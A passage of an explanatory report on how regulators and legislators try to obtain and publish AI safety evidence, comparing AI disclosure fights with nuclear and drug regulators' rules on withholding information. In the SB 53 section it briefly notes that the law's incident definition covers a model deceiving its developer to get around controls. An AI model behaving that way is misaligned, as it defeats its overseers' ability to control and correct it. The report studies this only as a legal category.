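> For each AI model that the AI Security Institute tested before release between January 1 and June 30, 2026, please give the number of working days the Institute had for testing, and say whether it sent the developer a written report. I am not asking for any results. If you cannot name a model or developer, please replace the name with a letter and release the rest. If you withhold anything, please state which exemption applies to each item.

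The institute could hardly object to replacing names with letters, since it has already replaced names with colours. The answer would show whether it gets weeks or a few days to test a model, which greatly affects how much its tests can find. In the last two sentences of the request, the requester asks for partial release, which all four laws allow in some form. This also makes it harder for officials to refuse the whole request because one part is sensitive.

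### The US refusal on its testing framework

On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier AI models, which officials had finished about a week earlier. The group also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the framework had (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On September 1, it sued four federal bodies and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

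The first release came quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages that officials had redacted so heavily that they showed little beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the text of the framework, the terms for AI companies to join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying "trusted partners", and records of the legal authority for both schemes. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

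But the government did have to describe what it was withholding. US courts usually require an agency to provide an itemised list of withheld records, with the exemption that it claims for each. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index, after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a federal appeals court recognised that requesters can't easily argue about documents they have never seen. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list:

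| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | National security, a secrecy law, internal privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | Internal privilege |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | National security, a secrecy law, commercial confidentiality |

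This list is more informative than the 132 blacked-out pages. The messages about trusted partners began on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving early users before the rules were finished. The first message came one day before OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6, which suggests a connection, but neither the company nor the model appears on the list.

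The government also cited the draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for the framework, but the version President Trump signed disclaims any licensing requirement. The list of 30 records includes no later legal analysis of the framework and no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Some of the grounds look stronger than others. The secrecy law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and rules for reviewing models don't sound much like threat information. US courts have also held that an agency can't use the privilege for internal deliberation to hide a policy it has adopted, and officials described the framework as finished. However, the government has claimed a separate privilege for presidential communications. It also needs only one valid ground to withhold each page, so the national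 security claim could be enough even if every other claim failed.

A judge can test these claims by reading the documents in private (*in camera* inspection). In 2013 a federal judge in Washington read a presidential directive on foreign aid this way. The government had claimed the presidential communications privilege, but the judge ordered it to release the directive, which was unclassified and had been widely circulated. The AI framework is only seven pages long, so a judge could quickly check the claim that no sentence is safe to release. The British tribunal and the EU's General Court can also read withheld documents without showing them to the requester.

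As of early November, no court appeared to have ruled on the government's grounds for withholding the document. Protect Democracy could still lose, because judges are reluctant to overrule officials on national security. Even so, within three months a narrow request and a lawsuit had produced the title, length and date of a document that the White House had declined to publish.

### California's yearly figures

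SB 53 removes most of its confidential filings from the scope of California's public records law. The exclusion covers critical safety incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and employee reports under the act's whistleblower rules. The Office of Emergency Services can therefore refuse a request for an incident report without weighing the public interest or looking for harmless passages to release.

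The public will get yearly summaries instead, starting in 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summaries could show how many incidents there were and roughly what kind. They won't identify the company or model, and the office need not include how it responded.

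The act's definition of an incident limits the figures further. It covers death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The missing biology filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms would not have counted unless someone had used the gap to cause harm. The first report could therefore list no incidents even if several companies had serious lapses that year.

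A small number above zero would be hard to interpret too. Only a few companies train models large enough to fall under the act, so readers might use public statements to guess which one was responsible, and guess wrongly. The office may respond by combining categories until the figures mean very little.

Requesters can still ask the office for records other than filings, such as the number of internal-use summaries it received each quarter, the form that developers fill in, and the number of staff who read the results. The office could refuse on public-interest grounds, but it would have to show that the balance clearly favours withholding. Staffing figures would help outsiders judge whether the office's staff have time to question what developers send.

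### Parliament's letters to Anthropic

Select committees of the UK House of Commons are cross-party groups of members that examine a department or a subject. One of them, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on October 13, 2026. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

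In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to the director of the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, that its request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

On November 27, three weeks after METR published its redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full version by December 4. He was willing to accept the missing material in another form and wanted to know the basis for each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

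Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". White also mentioned the company's work with the AI Security Institute and Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

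The committee had asked about each redaction, but Anthropic gave one explanation for all of them. It could have given a reason for each row of METR's published table without revealing anything new.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a second letter, asking for a confidential copy by Friday, December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. As of December 5, Anthropic had not publicly replied to the second request.

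Byrne's argument is strong because both of Anthropic's stated reasons concern what rivals would learn, and rivals would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. Anthropic could still object that members of parliament and their staff might leak the copy or lose it to hackers. It might also fear that legislatures in other countries would ask for the same. Anthropic raised neither point in its first letter, perhaps because Byrne had not offered confidentiality in the first request.

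### If Anthropic refuses again

The House of Commons delegates to select committees the power to "send for persons, papers and records". Committees normally begin with an informal request, as Byrne did, and issue a formal summons only if that fails, according to Hannah White, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank. The summons is often enough. Rupert and James Murdoch, for example, agreed to give evidence about phone hacking at their newspapers only after they received one.

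If a witness ignores the summons, the committee can ask the whole House to order the witness to comply. The House can treat continued refusal as contempt, an act that obstructs its work. In practice the penalty is a formal admonishment, according to Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*. The House last fined someone for contempt in 1666 and last imprisoned someone for it in 1880, and White thinks it highly doubtful that it would seriously consider either today.

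The threat has little effect on someone who isn't embarrassed by it, as one recent case showed. Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before a committee investigating false news. *Will they come when you do call for them?* (Evans, 2021) recounts that he then defied an order from the House, the first such order in nearly a century. The House admonished him in April 2019, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief political adviser.

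In 2021 the House of Commons Privileges Committee proposed making it a crime to defy a committee's order. Critics objected that juries would have to decide political questions. Evans, a former Commons clerk, thought the proposal workable and noted that similar powers in other parliaments had not led to a spate of oppressive summonses. After a consultation, the Privileges Committee again recommended legislation. The United States already has such a law, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a congressional subpoena. But only a committee or the full House or Senate can issue a subpoena, so the members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic in August about its models' hacking incidents could not compel it to respond.

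A select committee may also struggle to get the evidence from Anthropic, because it can compel only people within the UK, and Anthropic is an American company that probably keeps it in the US. The committee could summon the head of Anthropic's British office, who may never have seen the unredacted text. It could then ask in public why Anthropic had let METR read the evidence but wouldn't let Parliament read it in private. Anthropic is newly listed and wants governments to trust it, so it might find that question more uncomfortable than an admonishment.

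The committee would have a better chance of seeing the evidence if it asked for access instead of a copy. One or two technical advisers could read it on Anthropic's own equipment, as METR's staff do, and tell the committee in confidence whether it supports METR's estimate. The public would still be relying on someone else's reading, but the committee, unlike METR, doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill for its future work.

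## How nuclear regulators separate public from protected information

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants. Its rules presume that the public may read its final records, including its letters to and from the companies it regulates, with some exceptions. A company that wants the NRC to keep part of a document secret has to mark each passage and give its reasons under oath, and the NRC then decides whether to grant the request. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Parliament a single explanation for all the redactions in METR's assessment.

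### Classes of protected information

The exceptions differ in what they protect and in who decides that something needs protection.

| Class | What it covers | Who decides | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary information | Trade secrets and confidential business information | The NRC, at a company's request | NRC staff, and parties to a hearing who promise secrecy |
| Security-related information | Sensitive details outside the stricter classes, such as weaknesses that inspectors find | The NRC | Officials and members of Congress who need it |
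| Safeguards information | Unclassified details of how a plant defends itself | The NRC, under a law Congress passed for the purpose | People who need it and have passed a background check |
| National security information | Secrets whose release would damage national security | An official, under a presidential order | People with a clearance who need it |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapon designs and the production of nuclear material | Congress, in advance | People with a clearance who need it |

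Safeguards information is not classified, so guards and engineers can use it every day without a security clearance, but anyone who discloses it without permission can face a penalty.

Restricted Data, which AI developers encounter when they test models on nuclear weapons topics, is classified from its creation, without the official decision that ordinary classified information requires.

The legal label on protected information doesn't always reflect the danger of releasing it. Letters about a plant's physical protection that don't qualify as safeguards information legally count as "commercial or financial information", although the concern is sabotage.

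### A company's request to withhold

Suppose that an invented fuel company has a formula for predicting when fuel rods overheat, which it worked out from its own expensive experiments. It wants to rely on the formula in a licence application without giving it to rivals. The procedure is in section 2.390 of the NRC's regulations, which eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* reproduces as it stood in July 2026:

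1. The company marks every page that contains the formula and writes the ground for secrecy, such as "trade secret", next to the passage. The NRC may publish anything the company forgets to mark.
2. A senior official of the company signs an affidavit, a sworn statement that lists where each passage is and why it should stay secret.
3. The company puts the secret text in a separate document as far as possible. In practice it also supplies a public version with the gaps showing. One file that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released has the words "Text Withheld Under 10 CFR 2.390" at each gap.
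4. The NRC decides whether the formula really is confidential. It considers whether the company has kept it private, whether there is a sensible reason for companies to do so, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether public sources already contain it.
5. If the formula is confidential, the NRC weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the public's right to know the basis for its decision. It can publish a genuine trade secret if the public's right is stronger.
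6. If the NRC refuses the request, it gives the company written reasons and a date on which it will publish the document.

A company that wants environmental information withheld must also write a public summary of it, according to *Proprietary information*, CustomsMobile's copy of the relevant regulation.

A company that dislikes the outcome can ask for its document back. The NRC keeps any document that formed part of the basis for an official decision, so a company can't use evidence to win a licence and then remove it from the files. The NRC also keeps any document that someone has requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Companies once worried that the NRC meant to publish whatever it refused to return, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) separated the decision to keep a document from the decision to publish it in its rules.

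Outsiders can challenge the secrecy in two main ways. Formal participants in a licensing hearing can read the withheld text under a protective order, which forbids them to disclose it, and use it in their arguments. Anyone else can file a request under eCFR's *Freedom of Information Act Regulations*, the NRC's public records rules, and sue if it fails. But section 2.390 gives outsiders no part in steps 4 and 5. The NRC hears from the company, which has an incentive to ask for more secrecy, and the agency has to come up with the arguments for publication itself.

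### The disappearing statement of harm

Until November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also had to consider whether publication would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. It weighed what the information was worth, what it had cost to develop, and how easily a rival could duplicate it. The NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) removed this factor because the Supreme Court had rejected the same test in *Argus Leader*, a case about food stamps. The NRC didn't ask for public comment because it considered the change only procedural, and it expected the change to save companies only a little work.

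The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), advised clients that the affidavit still had to describe the harm that publication would cause, and that the NRC still had to weigh competitive harm against the public's interest.

The next change, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Modernization* (2026), published on August 11, targeted both of those provisions. It drops the statement of harm from the affidavit and replaces the company's "competitive position" with the vaguer "identified information". The NRC considered the change uncontroversial and set it to take effect on October 26 unless it received significant objections.

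The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the new wording keeps the balance between secrecy and openness, but that balance looks harder to strike. The NRC would still weigh the public's right to know against a "demonstrated concern" for protecting the information, but a company would no longer have to say what harm its release would cause. The Supreme Court's ruling on what agencies may withhold from requesters didn't forbid them to ask companies about harm. The NRC may even need that information later, because since 2016 an agency that refuses a records request has had to foresee harm from release.

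The NRC was making these changes under a May 2025 executive order that also sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. A regulator told to help an industry grow may be less sceptical about what that industry keeps secret. In a September 18 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers gave the NRC 15 days to list every rule and security programme it was changing under the order and to justify each change.

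### Documents taken offline after September 2001

By 2001, the NRC had put a great deal of technical material about power plants online. In October of that year, a month after the September 11 attacks, it took down its whole website, then restored it in stages as staff reviewed what might help an attacker. In October 2004, it closed its online document library for a second review and again restored it in parts. It also stopped publishing security findings about individual plants that year, and resumed in a limited form in 2006.

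Removing everything and then restoring the harmless parts is a reasonable response to a sudden fear, but it hides a lot of unrelated information.

Withholding documents can keep the public from learning about a dangerous leak, as happened in Erwin, Tennessee. Nuclear Fuel Services makes fuel there for the navy's reactors, and in 2004 the NRC began withholding nearly all its documents about the plant. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked, and the liquid could have collected in a shape that started an uncontrolled chain reaction. The public learned of the leak in 2007, from a yearly report to Congress. The NRC explained that it had been protecting information about naval fuel, but after members of Congress objected, it changed the policy and released many of the documents. A general account of the leak would not have helped a thief, and people living nearby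 had a strong interest in knowing about it.

### Mock attacks on power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) most sensitive test results come from exercises in which a mock attack force tries to break into a plant. These take place at each plant about every three years. Each plant must be able to defend itself against a defined set of attackers, weapons and tactics, called the design-basis threat. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how the exercises work.

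Inspectors first walk around the site, count the defenders and rehearse attacks on a model of the plant. They then design attacks on what look like the weakest points, with advice from US special forces. The mock attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the pool that holds used fuel. One group of guards fights them with simulated weapons while a second group keeps protecting the plant.

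According to the public report for 2025, the NRC inspected 18 sites and ran 33 exercises. Three more were cancelled because of bad weather and a government shutdown. The defence was effective in 30 exercises, ineffective in two and "marginal" in one, in which the guards saved the plant but the attackers simulated destroying some of the equipment they were after.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (2026) public report doesn't name the plants where the defence failed, but Congress gets more information. When the NRC sent the report to its oversight committees, it attached a second document with details of each finding and asked that only people who needed those details see them. The law also provides for a classified version where necessary, but the NRC had nothing classified to report for 2025.

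The NRC also publishes a colour showing how serious each security finding at a power plant is. Green means very low significance, and the other colours are more serious. All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to Green findings, so a plant whose guards lost to the mock attackers can look the same to the public as one with a minor lapse in its paperwork. There may be good reasons for the low rating, since plants have to put temporary protection in place until they fix a weakness, but those reasons are in material that only Congress can read.

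Critics have long suspected that secrecy makes plant security look better than it is. In 2003 Congress's auditors, who could read the protected records, reported that the NRC had played down some serious lapses, including a guard who slept on duty for more than half an hour. They also found that plants had used more guards in mock attacks than on ordinary days. The NRC objected that the auditors had given too little weight to improvements since 2001. It usually defends the secrecy by saying that details of weaknesses would help attackers.

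That answer is convincing for a weakness nobody has fixed, but much less so for one that a plant corrected three years ago. The report for 2025 doesn't give a date for making the details public.

The NRC publishes some inspection figures that are more useful than a verdict. Of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025, 41 came from cybersecurity inspections, which made up only 26 of the 285 inspection procedures staff completed. Readers can see where the industry is weakest without learning how to exploit any particular plant.

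The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans to stop staging these mock attacks itself after 2028 and instead watch a single exercise that each plant conducts. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) also proposes looser security rules, including changes to how plants handle safeguards information. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Plants know their own defences best and may find problems that inspectors would miss. But a plant that designs its own test has an incentive to make it easy, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because most of the results are secret.

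### The Progressive case

Unlike plant security plans, the design of a hydrogen bomb turned out to be something an outsider could work out at a desk. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how the bomb works. The government considered parts of it Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it without them, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, but the magazine refused. On March 9 federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and later that month he replaced the order with a longer-lasting injunction.

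Judge Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*). In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

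The magazine's supporters argued that there was hardly a secret to protect. According to expert statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and many competent scientists could have worked it out from public documents. Newspapers tried to test this. In June the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979), a public radio network in Minnesota, that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries to research the subject. The injunction barred Knoll from even confirming or denying what other people published.

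The ban lasted six months and 19 days. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the design independently, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published the article in November (MTSU, *United States v. Progressive Inc*). No higher court decided whether the government may suppress information that a private citizen has worked out from public sources. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), a book on the case, takes its title from the phrase critics use for that power.

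By asking a court to suppress particular passages, the government also confirmed to readers that those passages were largely right. The lawsuit led journalists who might never have cared about bomb physics to look for the information it was meant to hide.

The hydrogen bomb case is weak evidence that publishing such knowledge is harmless, because few readers could build the bomb even with the design. A six-month delay also made little difference in that case, but it would be ample time to repair most AI filters. Suppressing knowledge that others can reconstruct makes sense if somebody uses the delay to fix the problem.

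### What AI regulators could copy

The sworn, itemised request to withhold information would be the easiest nuclear practice to apply to AI. METR's table of withheld evidence already sorts Anthropic's secrets by topic. For each row, a company officer could sign a statement explaining what harm publication would do. A regulator could then accept some reasons, reject others and set dates for release. California's SB 53 already requires developers to justify their redactions, but nobody has to approve them. An AI rule should include the statement of harm that the NRC has been removing.

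The safeguards information category is also worth imitating. A similar category for AI would let US officials withhold a detail because it is hazardous, instead of calling it a business secret. It would also make it harder for companies to present business secrets as hazardous information.

The NRC's procedure works largely because companies need a licence. A reactor company has to convince the NRC that its design is safe, so it can't respond to an unwelcome disclosure decision by leaving the evidence out of its next application. An AI developer in the United States can leave evidence out of its reports, because no law yet requires it to get approval before releasing a model. If a regulator ordered it to publish a paragraph from this year's risk report, it could write a vaguer report next year. Rules on redaction would therefore need to be accompanied by a rule on what a report must contain.

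Nuclear regulators can also rely on decades of settled science. NRC staff can identify the smallest set of equipment whose loss would probably damage a reactor's core, so they have a good idea of which details would help a saboteur. Nobody has a comparable list for AI models. To judge whether a training method would speed up other laboratories, a regulator would need to know what those laboratories had already discovered, which they keep secret.

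## How drug regulators publish evidence that companies call confidential

Drug companies must give regulators their trial results before they can sell a medicine, so drug agencies already hold the kind of evidence that an AI regulator would have to ask for. Companies have long called much of this evidence confidential, but agencies in the United States and Europe now publish some of it, and outsiders can compare it with what the companies said in public.

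### What the FDA publishes and what it keeps secret

After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, it posts its own medical and statistical reviews, which describe the trials the company submitted and their results. *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project*, a guide for researchers who compare medicines, explains how they check these reviews against medical journals to find trials that companies never published. The FDA's website has few documents on drugs approved before 1997.

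The FDA removes trade secrets, which its rules define as commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices for making a product. This covers the recipe for a pill but not the result of a trial. The agency also removes a wider class called confidential commercial information. Federal employees can be prosecuted for disclosing either kind without legal authority, but not for redacting too much.

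When the FDA decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter listing its reasons. Until 2025 it published these letters only for drugs it later approved. It presumed that even the existence of an unapproved application was confidential. In *Reviving the FDA's Authority to Publicly Explain*, the legal scholar Herder (2018) called it puzzling that the FDA withheld the other letters, since the public-health case for releasing them was so strong.

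An FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters in 2010, and companies replied that the law forbade it. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the agency from 2017 to 2019, later gave a different reason for not publishing them. "Issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources," he wrote, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, because staff would have had to redact every letter.

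Companies do have a commercial argument for confidentiality. A letter may reveal for the first time how a company designed its main trial, and FDA Law Blog's *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* warns that the FDA's criticisms could help rivals avoid the same mistakes. The FDA's *Complete Response Letters* lists almost the same effect as a benefit, since developers can "avoid blind alleys and common missteps". Both descriptions are accurate, because avoiding those mistakes saves rivals money and means fewer patients volunteer for trials that were never going to work.

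### What companies left out of their announcements

While the letters were secret, the public usually learned why the FDA had rejected a drug only from the company's press release. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Peter Lurie and five other FDA employees, who could read the letters, checked how complete those releases were. They examined all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the agency's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They split each letter and press release into separate statements, sorted these by subject, and counted how many of the FDA's statements had a match in the company's release.

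| What the FDA told the companies | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for not approving | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Concerns about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Concerns about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 |

Companies issued no release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. They mentioned 52 of the 341 safety and efficacy concerns (15%).

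In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, a post on a law blog for the drug industry, Karst and Torrente (2015) objected that the study didn't say how many of the 687 reasons were important. That is a fair criticism of the 14% figure, because the letters gave about 11 reasons each and a company could reasonably leave minor ones out of a press release. But it doesn't explain why six of the seven companies whose trials had shown more deaths among treated patients didn't mention those deaths. Seven is a small number, and some of the differences may have been due to chance, but doctors and trial volunteers would have wanted to know.

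Karst and Torrente also suspected that the FDA wanted the letters public so that it could answer companies that called its decisions arbitrary. The agency probably did want that, and outsiders couldn't repeat the count while the letters were secret.

A later study by FDA staff, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), looked at an earlier stage, when the agency can refuse to review an application at all. It found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, and 35 of the 644 reasons for them.

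### The letters since July 2025

On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters and called the release "radical transparency". The lawyers Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that the FDA had already posted the vast majority of them because it had later approved the drugs. The FDA's practice changed on September 4, when it released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly.

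The FDA redacts complete response letters unevenly, roughly as the definition of a trade secret would suggest. According to Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), it often blacks out a great deal about manufacturing but much less about clinical and statistical problems, and it leaves the company and product names visible.

Some companies adapted quickly. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026) reports that Disc Medicine published its own letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026, and that its chief executive told investors the company was proud to be part of the new standard. Capricor, whose cell therapy for muscular dystrophy the FDA had rejected, complained that it had received no warning and that the agency had misread its data.

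From September 2025, the FDA alone decided what to redact from the drug rejection letters it published. On April 20, 2026, a law firm representing an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to give companies notice before publication and a chance to respond. This process would mirror one the FDA already uses for other company records, according to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026). In the petition, the firm listed secrets it said the FDA had failed to redact from letters to companies including Lykos Therapeutics and Stealth BioTherapeutics, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* (2026).

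The agency stopped publishing that month but didn't confirm the pause until July. Days later it posted 14 more letters (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026). On October 2, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) put the letters first in the agency's plans for the coming year and cited the 85% figure from 2015. By November 12 the agency seemed to have stopped publishing again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

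The policy is fragile partly because it depends on the commissioner. Marty Makary, who introduced it, asked Congress in April to authorize publication explicitly and left the FDA in May. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the agency also planned to propose a rule in October that would widen the commissioner's discretion, but the next commissioner could use that discretion to stop publishing.

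It's too early to say whether companies have become more honest. Disc may have been unusually open, and a company that expects the FDA to publish its letter has a reason to describe it accurately. Anyone can now repeat Lurie's count on the letters the FDA has released and compare the share of omitted concerns with the original 85%.

### Europe's clinical reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, publishes the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications. It does so under policy 0070, which it adopted in October 2014. The reports are detailed accounts of trials, and a report on one trial can run to thousands of pages. The EMA left publication of individual patients' records for a later phase, according to RAPS's *EMA Revises Guidance on Publication*.

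The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam after Britain voted to leave the EU, and resumed it in 2023. It now aims to publish within 120 days of its expert committee's opinion on a medicine, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA’s Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data*.

The company proposes redactions and the EMA decides on them. According to EMA's *Questions and answers*, the company lists each passage it considers commercially confidential in a table, with the page, the section and a justification. It must show that the information isn't already public and that disclosure would undermine its legitimate economic interests. Certara, a company that advises drug developers, warns clients that the EMA will reject redactions of whole paragraphs or pages. The agency has turned down most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed,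 according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*.

Dividing the work this way avoids two of the FDA's problems. The company knows its own secrets, so the agency is less likely to publish one by accident, and the company does the slow first pass through the documents. The EMA still needs staff to check the proposed redactions, and companies have a strong incentive to propose too many.

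The agency also allows some temporary redactions. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* covers interim results from trials in which patients and doctors still don't know who is getting the drug. Publishing those results could lead people to guess who is getting it, or to drop out. This reason for redaction no longer applies once the trial is unblinded.

This strictness can encourage companies to leave information out of their reports. A senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others that this was the safest way to protect a secret, Citeline reports. Companies can do this only to a limited extent, because an international guideline specifies what a clinical report should contain and the EMA can ask for anything missing.

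### The PTC ruling

Outsiders can also request a trial report under the EU's public records law, Regulation 1049/2001. In 2015 the EMA told PTC Therapeutics, an American company, that it planned to release one of PTC's reports to another drug company with a few passages redacted. The report was about Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. PTC sued, arguing that the courts should presume the whole report confidential, as they do with merger files.

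PTC lost in the EU's General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice in January 2020, although an adviser to the higher court had recommended ruling in its favour. The judges held that the EMA could examine and release the report without first presuming it was confidential. A company that objects must explain how releasing particular passages would harm its interests, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical.

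The ruling is more useful to a regulator that wants to publish than to an outsider seeking documents from a reluctant regulator. The judges treated the general presumption of confidentiality as optional for EU bodies. The Commission could therefore still try to rely on one to withhold a developer's AI risk report, but a developer could not easily stop the AI Office from releasing part of a report by calling the whole document a secret.

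### What reviewers found in the Tamiflu reports

Governments bought large stocks of the influenza drug Tamiflu in the 2000s in case of a pandemic, hoping it would prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. Britain alone spent about £424 million. These hopes relied heavily on an analysis of ten trials sponsored by the manufacturer, Roche, only two of which had been published in full in medical journals.

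In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed this out to Cochrane, a network of researchers that reviews medical evidence. Tom Jefferson, Peter Doshi and others on its influenza team then asked Roche for the full reports. The EMA gave them some in 2011, and Roche handed over the rest in 2013, after a public campaign by *The BMJ*.

Their review, published in April 2014, was much less favourable than the earlier analysis. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. It seemed to reduce pneumonia, but most trials relied on unverified reports of pneumonia instead of a strict definition. The drug caused vomiting in about one extra person for every 22 who took it as a treatment.

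Roche disagreed with the conclusions. In 2015 another team, working through a foundation that Roche had supported, published an analysis of individual patients' records in *The Lancet* and found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza who took the drug. Before 2013 outsiders could not tell whether the trials supported the claim. Full access didn't settle the dispute, but it let them argue over whether to count every patient treated for suspected flu or only those who tested positive, a question other scientists can judge for themselves.

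### Yale's data project

Some trial data can't go on a public website, because a patient's age, illness and dates of treatment may identify the person. The Yale University Open Data Access project, founded in 2011, acts as an intermediary for such data. Its first case was Infuse, a protein made by Medtronic that helps bones fuse after spinal surgery. Critics had accused researchers paid by the company of playing down its harms.

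Medtronic gave Yale its trial data on Infuse, its bone-fusion product, and paid for two independent reviews. Yale chose teams at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University, which worked separately. In 2013 the York team reported that Infuse improved bone fusion but reduced pain by too little to matter to patients, and that the evidence on cancer was inconclusive. The Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft and possible important harms. Readers could see that the two teams, using the same data, agreed on the main point but differed in emphasis.

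In 2014 Johnson & Johnson let Yale decide who may use its trial data. Researchers submit a plan, which Yale approves or refuses. Approved researchers normally analyse the records on a secure system that doesn't let them download the data. Yale's project publishes the requests. Companies fund the project and choose whether to take part, so, like METR, it depends to some extent on their goodwill, but participating companies don't pick the researchers or approve their conclusions.

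### Applying this to AI

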